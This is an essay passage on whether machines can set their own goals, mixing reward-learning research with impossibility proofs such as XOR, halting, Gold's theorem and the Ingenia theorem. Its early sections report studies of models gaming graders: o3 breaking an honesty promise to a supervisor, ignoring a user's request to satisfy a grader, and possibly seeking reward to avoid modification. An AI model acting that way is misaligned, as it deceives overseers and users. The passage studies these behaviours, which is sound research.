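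This is a good argument against the idea that a chess program will suddenly develop plans for the world. It is much weaker as an argument about machines in general, and the paper doesn't offer it as one. The paper accepts that people could create a machine with wide-ranging desires, and that natural selection, which it treats as a kind of programmer, gave animals theirs. It also considers an example from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a computer controls a character that earns points by saving sheep and learns to keep the character away from a wolf. According to the paper, the computer has learned one sequence of moves that scores well, rather than acquired a wish to survive, and it wouldn't avoid a different predator.

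Since AlphaZero, companies have begun deliberately training systems to handle almost any request, so the systems' goals are broad from the start. Training is also an outside influence. The paper defines a desire as a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring something about. Training by reward adjusts a system's dispositions directly, not by way of a desire it already has, so it can change what the system wants as well as what it believes. Since the people running the training supply the rewards, someone might still expect the new desires to be the ones those people intended.

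### Goals that nobody chose

A machine's goals often aren't the ones its makers intended. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The designers wanted the agent to go after coins, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent would keep running without collecting it.

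Training could not prevent this, because a player that aimed for coins and one that aimed only for the right-hand end would each collect a thousand coins in a thousand training levels and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only in a level where the coin was somewhere else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. Later work has moved towards predicting it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see how an agent's training history shapes what it pursues. They single out salient features of the environment as an influence.

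Similar things happen with language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Owain Evans and others in which training a model to call birds by their 19th-century names also led it to express 19th-century opinions the researchers had not chosen, including that a woman's place is in the home.

A model can also come to aim at the scoring itself. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts, and a model that knows this can work out what the grader rewards and deliver that instead of what its developers want. Nobody can see the difference as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two aims. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a training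 run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They used documents rather than a line in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the line as a test.

Each copy then got a coding job in which it had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap due to beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning.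 In another example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader was rewarding even ones, and it disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader.

This doesn't happen in every training run. In December 2026 the LessWrong user vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when they tried the same method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning. The test also doesn't show what kind of goal o3 had. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval as a final goal from one that seeks it as a subgoal, to protect something else such as its freedom from further modification, but their method counts both.

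Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for explaining why traits like this spread. It separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. A trait can spread even when the grader scores only whether the task was done. As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks and thinks about what the grader will check in 20 of them. Of those 20 attempts, 15 succeed, and of the other 80, 40 do. If training reinforces all 55 successes equally, the trait's share rises from 20% to 27% (15 out of 55). Another round at the same success rates raises it to 36%.

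*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with the Price equation, a formula biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In simulations with a fixed reward function, traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common and those that tended to accompany bad ones became rarer, although the reward function included neither kind of trait. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what will earn reward helps in every kind of task, while a trick that works in one kind is useless in the next. If that is right, the broad training that makes a model useful also makes it more likely to seek reward.

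Developers can work to reduce cheating. The security startup Gray Swan tested how often models cheat to pass a check. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, and models from several other companies at 10% or more. A low rate is an encouraging sign about a model's behaviour but weaker evidence about its goals, because a model that wanted only the grader's approval would also stop cheating once it expected graders to punish it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a hidden shortcut can become more common while a model's ordinary performance score holds steady or even improves, and that some shortcuts are hard to remove once learned.

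Defenders of the origin argument can account for these cases only by changing their claim. OpenAI wrote the grader, chose the tasks and ran the training, so it caused o3's interest in graders. But it would be strange to say that OpenAI gave the model a goal that it then had to devise an experiment to detect. Parents whose strictness turns a child into a rebel have likewise caused the rebellion without assigning it. So a machine's goal can come from something other than its designer's intention. In one sense, a self-set goal is a goal that nobody gave the system, and running to the right in CoinRun arguably qualifies.

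A system can end up with a goal its makers did not intend without having chosen that goal. Training gave the CoinRun agent a habit of heading for the right-hand wall, much as a childhood fright can leave someone with a fear of dogs. The agent never compared the wall with the coins and decided in favour of the wall. The late version of o3 comes closer to choosing, because it could represent what two parties wanted, recognise that they conflicted and pick one. But it was picking whose wishes to follow, and the leaning towards graders that decided its choice also came from training. To find out whether a system can choose a goal, researchers need to watch one that has several goals open to it and no grader or user to please. Some have tried to arrange roughly this by leaving AI agents without a task.

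## What it takes to prove that a system can never learn a task

An experiment that leaves AI agents without a task could show that a machine can set its own goals, in at least one sense of the phrase, but it couldn't show that machines never will. That claim also covers systems nobody has built, trained on data nobody has collected.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls that prominent computer scientists predicted that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and that machines later did both. The scientists had based their predictions on what machines had failed to do so far.

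Mathematicians do prove that some things will never happen. Nobody will ever find two even numbers that add up to an odd one, and we know this without checking them all, because every even number is twice some whole number and so the sum of two of them is as well. The proof uses something that all the cases have in common. To prove that a machine can never learn a task, we likewise need to know exactly which cases we are talking about. Take the claim that a machine can't learn chess. Before anyone could prove it, they would have to specify:

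- the class of systems, because the claim is true of a pocket calculator and false of AlphaZero;
- the task, because making legal moves is much easier than beating the world champion;
- the measure of success, because a program that wins 60% of its games has learned chess by some standards and not by others;
- the data, because a learner that saw only the opening moves of each game would have no way to find out what counts as winning;
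- the resources, because a program that could examine every possible game would play perfectly, but no computer has the time.

A change to any of these can turn a true claim into a false one.

### Why a single unit can't compute exclusive-or

The best-known impossibility result about neural networks concerns a tiny task called exclusive-or. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end often works this way, since flipping either switch changes the light and flipping both leaves it as it was.

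The system is a threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is less. Training can change only the two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the bias, $b$. To compute exclusive-or, these three numbers would have to satisfy one condition for each possible pair of inputs:

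| First input | Second input | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $b < 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 + b \geq 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 + b \geq 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$ |

Both *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course text, and lecture slides by Mitesh Khapra show that the conditions contradict each other. Adding the two middle rows gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \geq 0$, or $w_1 + w_2 + b \geq -b$. The top row makes $b$ negative, so $-b$ is positive and $w_1 + w_2 + b$ must be too. But the bottom row requires $w_1 + w_2 + b$ to be negative, so no values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ satisfy all four conditions.

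The proof shows that no choice of the unit's two weights and bias lets it perform the task. It therefore covers every possible training method and any amount of data, because training can only set those three numbers.

The proof no longer applies once we add two more units, called a hidden layer, between the inputs and the output. *Step-wise Demonstration of XOR Function Using Artificial Neural Networks*, an online teaching exercise, has one hidden unit detect "first input only" and the other detect "second input only". For example, the first unit can use weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of −0.5, and the second can use −1 and 1 with the same bias. The output unit gives each of them a weight of 1 and also has a bias of −0.5, so it outputs 1 if either has fired.

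| First input | Second input | "First only" unit | "Second only" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or, but it would be a mistake to conclude that neural networks can't.

### How people read a narrow proof as a broad one

Many people made roughly that mistake. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about a type of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. They studied perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights, especially those whose detectors each take input from only a small part of a picture.

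One of their results is that such a perceptron can't reliably tell whether a figure is in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would separate them again. No detector covers both ends, so the detectors on the left have to add evidence for "connected" when the left end changes, and those on the right have to do the same for the right end. When both ends change, the perceptron adds up the evidence and wrongly outputs "connected". This is exclusive-or again, with the changes at the two ends as the inputs. An ordinary computer program can solve the problem by marking one black square, then its black neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and then checking whether any black squares are left unmarked.

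Neural network researchers already knew that extra layers would help. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a 1961 review according to which layered networks could compute any logical function, but nobody had found a general way to train the inner layers. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and it turned to adaptive antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and built a robot called Shakey. Both groups had moved on by about 1966, so the book can't have made them leave, though Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the Stanford Research Institute group's decision in person.

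Minsky and Papert proved much less about layered networks. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers, and their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension was "sterile". But they called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgement. In a later article, Olazaran describes how people still took their proofs to show that neural networks had no future, and he attributes this reading to the growing authority of the rival, rule-based approach. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) agreed that people had read the book as a proof that neural networks were dead, but said that he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this" and that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons *can* do.

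By the time Papert wrote this, researchers had found ways to train hidden layers. One network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles, and Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned or that it had taken so long. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, so the intuitive judgement was wrong even though the theorems were right.

Another task that Minsky and Papert used against perceptrons was telling whether a picture has an odd or even number of dots. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out that people can't do this at a glance with a newspaper photograph. A proof that machines can't do something tells us how they differ from people only if people can do it. Such proofs can also take a long time. By Papert's account, he and Minsky had studied perceptrons for years and knew them extremely well, yet it sometimes took them years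 more to prove one of their intuitions or discover that it was badly flawed. It would probably be harder to prove that a language model can't set its own goals, because a language model is far more complex than a perceptron and we have a much clearer idea of what connectedness is than of what it is to set a goal.

### Questions that no program can answer

A threshold unit can't learn exclusive-or because it can't represent that function. There are other tasks that no computer program can solve. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

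Suppose somebody has written a program, Checker, that always correctly determines whether a given program will stop on a given input. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Checker's answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". If we run Contrary on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Checker's answer about it is. Checker is therefore wrong about Contrary, so no program like Checker can exist.

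This proof covers every program on every computer, with unlimited time and memory. Someone would need a result like this to show that no computer could ever set its own goals. But it probably applies to people too. Fox defends the physical Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that an ideal computer can compute anything a physical process can. If that is true and the brain is a physical system, people can't solve the halting problem in general either. It would also follow that if choosing goals is a computation that people can do, some program could do it too.

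Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject a closely related principle. They say it is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that simulating a brain would require equations and measurements that nobody can obtain. They are right that nobody has proved it. But proving that goal-setting is uncomputable would require showing that the thesis is false or that choosing a goal isn't a computation, and nobody has done either yet.

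The halting problem is also unsolvable only in general. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the halting problem that people can't in general guarantee control over an intelligent machine. Fox partly disagrees. He finds that Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to many other questions about programs, doesn't in general apply to traits such as being moral or being safely contained. Even where the argument works, it leaves open whether we could verify a particular machine designed for verification.

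### Answers that the examples don't reveal

A system might represent the right answer and still have no way to find it from the data it gets. E. Mark Gold proved a famous result of this kind in 1967, in *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold's learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes that guess.

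For example, suppose the sentences are strings of the letter *a*. One possible language contains only *a*, another contains *a* and *aa*, another contains *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, and so on for every finite length. There is also an infinite language that contains all the strings. A teacher who wants to defeat the learner can repeat *a* until the learner guesses the language containing only *a*. The learner has to guess this eventually, since it might be right. The teacher then adds *aa* and repeats both strings until the learner guesses the language containing just those two, and continues in this way.

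If the learner ever stops changing its guess to match the strings it has been shown, it fails to learn one of the finite languages. If it always changes its guess, the teacher will eventually present every string in the infinite language, and the learner will never settle on that language. So no learner can learn all of these languages, however much computing power it has.

The result depends on the data the learner gets. If the teacher also says which strings are *not* in the language, the learner can start by guessing the infinite language. Whenever the teacher rejects a string, the learner can switch to the finite language that ends just before the shortest string rejected so far, and it will eventually settle on the right language. Children learn to speak although they mostly hear sentences, not lists of non-sentences. This is compatible with Gold's result, and it suggests that children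 get other kinds of information, never consider most of the possible languages, or don't need to get the language exactly right.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) uses a cryptographic hash function as an example of a function that is easy to compute but that machines can't learn from examples. A hash function turns any text into a short string of apparently random characters, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. Anyone who has the formula can compute the string quickly. But if the function is as secure as cryptographers hope, seeing a million texts and their strings doesn't help someone predict the string for a new text. Nobody has proved that any such function is secure, so this example is weaker than Gold's theorem, which needs no such assumption.

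People can carry out procedures like this with pen and paper. Guerzhoy argues that whether a system can learn this behaviour depends on what the data leave out. If the data include the person's working, the learner may be able to pick up the procedure. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the learner will fail, but so would a human observer. Anyone who uses such a case to show a limit of machines has to explain why the information is missing for machines but not for people.

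### Why no learner is best at everything

Training data alone doesn't determine the right answer for cases a learner hasn't seen, which can look like a proof that machines can't really learn anything. Suppose a learner sees three of the four cases of a rule on two bits: two zeros give 0, and a single 1 in either position gives 1. Both exclusive-or and ordinary "or" fit these cases, but for two ones, exclusive-or gives 0 and "or" gives 1.

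A threshold unit that fits the three cases will always predict 1, as the inequalities showed. A learner with a hidden layer might predict either. If every possible rule is equally likely, each learner will be right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this to all learning methods, which do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems.

However, the average gives equal weight to every rule, including an enormous number with no pattern. The tasks people care about do have patterns. If "or" were much more common than exclusive-or, the threshold unit would usually be right. Its tendency to choose "or" is an inductive bias, a built-in preference that decides between patterns when the data allow several. Convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, learn from photographs easily because their inductive bias suits the structure of photographs.

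Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function, whatever the no-free-lunch theorem implies about the average over all functions. A proof that machines can't learn to set goals would therefore have to show that no inductive bias suits this task. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for human-like intelligence, but says nobody has proved that finding them is mathematically impossible. The theorem also applies to brains. Evolution gave people biases that suit the world they live in, and if the theorem ruled out learning to set goals, children couldn't learn it either.

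Guerzhoy makes a related point about worst cases. Computer scientists study the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". They generally believe that no fast method works for every list, but a fast method exists if each condition mentions only two of the letters. So proving that a type of problem is hard in general doesn't prove that a particular example of it is hard. Likewise, someone who shows that some behaviour is unlearnable still has to show that setting goals is an example of it.

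### What a network could do and what training finds

People who expect machines to do everything often cite the universal approximation theorem. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook, introduces it with the remark that neural networks "can compute any function at all". If choosing a goal is a function from situations to goals, it seems to follow that some network can do it.

The universal approximation theorem is more restricted than that. Landgrebe and Smith state it roughly as follows. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and any margin of error $\varepsilon$. Then there is a network $g$ with one hidden layer such that

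$$\sup_{x \in K} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert < \varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

Here $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain the network's weights and biases, and $\sigma$ is the function that each hidden unit applies to its total. $\sigma$ can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial. The left-hand side is the network's largest error in the region.

A plot of the temperature over one day shows why this is plausible. One hidden unit can produce a step up and another a step down, and together they make a bump. With 24 bumps of the right heights, one for each hour, we get a rough copy of the curve. With 1,440 bumps, one for each minute, the copy is more accurate, but it takes 2,880 hidden units. The theorem puts no limit on how many units a function might need.

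Someone who already had the temperature curve could set the heights by hand. Training has to find them from examples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Hutter, in *Universality of Neural Networks*, calls the ability to approximate a function a necessary precondition for learning it, which doesn't make it sufficient. For instance, a large network could represent a hash function on texts of limited length, but examples wouldn't help anyone find the weights.

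If there were weights that solved a task, the training procedure for Rosenblatt's perceptron was certain to find them in a finite number of steps, but for many tasks there were none. Adding hidden layers removed this limit on what a network could represent, but training was no longer guaranteed to succeed.

The theorem also applies only to a bounded region, so a network that copies one day's temperatures very closely might predict anything for the following week. And it assumes that there is a fixed function to copy. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour follows one, and their case against human-like AI rests on that doubt. But they agree that the theorem shows that the capacity to represent functions "is not the bottleneck". If so, nobody will show that networks can't set goals the way Minsky and Papert showed that some perceptrons can't detect connectedness. The proof would have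 to be about data, training or the nature of the task.

### Proofs that depend on an assumption

Many results in computer science show only that a task is hard if some other task is hard. Two of the most widely used assumptions behind such results turned out to be false in October 2026.

One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 9, the first three do. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so researchers adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis put the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

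Researchers then used these hypotheses to show that other problems were hard. For example, they proved that a substantially faster way of checking whether any three of $n$ points lie on a straight line would give a substantially faster method for 3SUM. Since researchers assumed no such method existed, there seemed little point in looking for a faster way to check the points.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with a method that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered and that they then simplified and extended. It lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, and the method has so much fixed overhead that it may have no practical use. But any reduction in the exponents, however small, is enough to refute the hypotheses.

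The evidence for these hypotheses had seemed good. Both problems can be turned into a third, about triangles in networks, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams say many researchers had come to regard as one of the most reliably hard problems in their field. The two had tried approaches similar to the successful one and failed, and they reported that they couldn't improve on the standard method for versions of 3SUM that use four or more numbers. A month later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), improved on it for every odd-sized version, including those with five and seven numbers.

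Fischer (2026) writes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the lower bounds that rested on the two hypotheses became "vacuous". The reasoning that connects the problems is still correct, so a faster method for the three-points problem would still give a faster one for 3SUM. But this is no longer a reason to think that the three-points problem is hard, and nobody now knows whether it is.

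Some older theorems about the same problems still hold because they don't depend on the hypotheses. For example, mathematicians had proved that any method that works only by adding distances and taking the smaller of two needs about $n^3$ steps to compute shortest paths. The new method avoids this limit by converting the problem into one about counting triangles and then multiplying matrices. Like the proof about exclusive-or, these theorems are certain but cover a narrower class of methods than the one people wanted to know about.

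Fischer still values hardness hypotheses as "signposts that tell us where not to look", and thinks it matters less whether they are ultimately true than whether they mark the limits of current techniques. He rebuilds many of the lost results on a different hypothesis, about finding evenly spaced numbers in a set. The claim that machines can't set their own goals could be similarly useful if it accurately described what present methods can't do. But that is a much weaker claim than that machines will never set their own goals, and it would need replacing when the methods change.

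### What there would be to prove about goals

In the weakest sense, a machine sets its own goal if it chooses one. A program of a few lines can pick at random from "write a poem", "sort the photographs" and "learn about beetles", then start on whichever it picked, and no person makes that choice. For any class of systems that includes this program, this one example refutes the claim that setting a goal in this sense is impossible.

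A defender of the claim may mean that the machine must choose its goals *well*, as a good scientist chooses a research question. They would then need a measure of success, which could be the verdict of experts ten years later. That would make it an ordinary learning task, with the present state of a field as the input and a question as the output. To prove that no machine can learn it, someone would need a precise mathematical description of the situations and the good answers. Guerzhoy names the lack of such a description as one of the main barriers to proving that machines can't learn human behaviour in general. Claude's success in choosing the next step of a research project is a reason to doubt that the more modest versions of the task are impossible.

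The defender might instead object that a person wrote the list. The claim then uses a different sense of "own", in which a goal is the system's own if nobody gave it to the system. But inputs and outputs can't define a task in this sense, because two machines could behave identically while only one had received its goal from a person. An impossibility claim would be about the machines' histories, and no theorem about learning would help settle it.

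Goals that serve a system's survival raise a similar problem. We could test whether a robot recharges itself before its battery runs out, and robots can do that. Jaeger would reply that the robot must also produce its own parts. But making parts is a physical process, and a result about what programs can compute or learn wouldn't show what engineers can build. Before trying to prove anything, researchers would have to agree on how much of itself a system must produce, and they haven't.

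Examining and revising a goal looks more promising, because it does seem to have an input (the present goal and what the system knows) and an output (the goal it has afterwards). If any change counts, the task is as trivial as picking from a list, since a program can overwrite its stored goal. If only changes for good reasons count, we need a test for good reasons, and followers of Hume and followers of Kant disagree about whether there could be one for final goals.

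We can prove that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever overwrite its goal. Suppose we take any program, give it a stored goal, and add a final instruction that replaces that goal. The new program changes its goal only if the original program stops, so a general test for goal changes would also solve the halting problem. This is an impossibility result with a clearly defined task and class of systems. But it limits our ability to predict what machines will do, and it holds only because some programs do change their goals.

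Papert noticed the same difficulty in old arguments about the mind, which tended to claim that "you can never get to" general ideas, say, from associations alone. He asked how anyone could state such a claim rigorously without a precise theory of human thought. Nobody has a precise theory of goal-setting either. People can at least record human behaviour as a whole, and two recent attempts to prove that AI has a permanent limit start from that behaviour.

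## Two attempts to prove that human-like AI is impossible

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that even an ideally equipped engineer couldn't train a machine to behave like a person. Their imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia, has a perfect record of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. They assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they claim that finding it by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

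### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues represent a situation $s$ as a string of $n$ bits. Out of the set $B$ of all possible behaviours, a smaller set $B_s$ counts as human-like in that situation. Ingenia can draw samples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and has to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed length, for which

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

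The fraction is the probability that a blind guess produces a human-like behaviour. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, and it can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a blind guess succeeds 1% of the time. With situations of 100 bits and a margin of $1/n^2$, Ingenia's program only has to succeed 1.01% of the time. The learning method only has to produce such a program with non-negligible probability. The bar is deliberately low, because anyone who can't learn to meet it certainly can't learn to imitate people well.

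The proof is a reduction, like the one that connects the three-points problem to 3SUM. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get sample strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to work out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

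Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give the samples to Ingenia's method.
2. Test the program that it returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats the coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each attempt has some chance of producing a program that beats the coin toss. Even if that chance were only 1 in 100, at least one of 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. If no program can beat the coin toss, every attempt will fail. So a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve the puzzle quickly. Since there shouldn't be a fast method for the puzzle, there can't be one for Ingenia's problem.

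Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in easy tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the result to the whole mind and to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could quickly model the parts and put them together would have a fast method for the whole.

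### What the proof leaves out

Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but in the proof its samples come from the puzzle, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as having no special connection to human cognition. Guerzhoy thinks this is where the proof fails. In the informal statement, the source of Ingenia's samples, $\mathcal{D}$, is human behaviour. In the appendix, the method has to succeed "regardless of the distribution", which means on any source that a computer can sample from quickly. Even if no method can succeed on every such source, one might still succeed on human behaviour.

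Guerzhoy points out that replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" would not change any step of the mathematics. The same argument would then prove that machines can't learn to classify ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, which they have done successfully since 2012. ImageNet is one fixed collection, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations get more complex, but Guerzhoy also has a simpler example that avoids this objection. A learner can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale for pictures of any size, and the argument would "prove" that impossible too.

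If the theorem is about arbitrary sources, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the theorem is about people, the proof is missing a step that would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a safe lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every possible source may make it much harder.

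One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is nearly as varied as an arbitrary source. This seems unlikely, since a person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules. Another way would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people may only carry out algorithms that resemble known ones. If the training data contained code for all of those, the learner could probably use it. He claims only that nobody has shown that human behaviour can't be learned.

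Van Rooij described the result more cautiously in a talk before the paper came out. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, the theorem showed that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This matters because engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design for its inductive bias. No repaired proof appears to have been published, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still warns against mistaking AI systems for minds.

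Language models also seem to meet the theorem's low standard already. Suppose the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word. If 50 words out of 50,000 would read naturally, a blind guess succeeds 0.1% of the time, and language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that any existing system meets the standard, because the resemblance to people breaks down under rigorous testing. But a system can make many mistakes that no person would make and still do far better than a blind guess.

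Their better answer is that intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows. They allow that the task may be manageable for very simple situations, but say that it takes an astronomical amount of computation at human levels of complexity. However, an NP-hard problem can still be easy at every size anyone needs, and the theorem doesn't determine the size at which the problem becomes hard. So even a repaired proof would leave open how far learning could get before it required too much computation.

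### Why a good bet can ruin most people

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a stronger conclusion. They say that general AI is mathematically impossible, not just too expensive to find. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022 and revised in 2025, argue roughly as follows:

1. General AI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
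2. The only way to get this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. That requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore general AI is impossible.

*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) uses "complex system" to mean more than a complicated one. It contrasts complex systems with "logic systems" such as a steam engine, whose parts keep interacting in the same ways wherever it is. A complex system can acquire new parts and new kinds of behaviour, as a child does when learning to swim or play tag, and it changes with its surroundings. It is also non-ergodic, which is the most technical part of the paper's case.

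A process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible examples at once:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average of some quantity $X$ over time in a single case, and the right side is its average over all cases.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two come apart. You toss a coin, and your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for heads and by 0.6 for tails. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so it looks as if you should gain 5% a round. Suppose that four people start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two tosses:

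| First toss | Second toss | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | $225 |
| Heads | Tails | $90 |
| Tails | Heads | $90 |
| Tails | Tails | $36 |

The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four people have lost money. Someone who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about $13,000, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

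Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour creates a similar problem for machine learning. A learning method picks the program that makes the fewest errors on its examples, but few errors there reliably predict few errors in future only if the future cases come from the same source in the same proportions. For instance, a program trained on records up to 2019 of what people ask their pharmacist would have been badly prepared for the pandemic in spring 2020. They hold that people and their surroundings always change in this way, so no sample of past behaviour, however large, can represent future behaviour.

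They are right that the usual mathematical guarantees fail when the source changes, but that doesn't make failure certain. A restaurant can't guarantee that next month's customers will want what last month's did, yet it usually plans its menu well enough.

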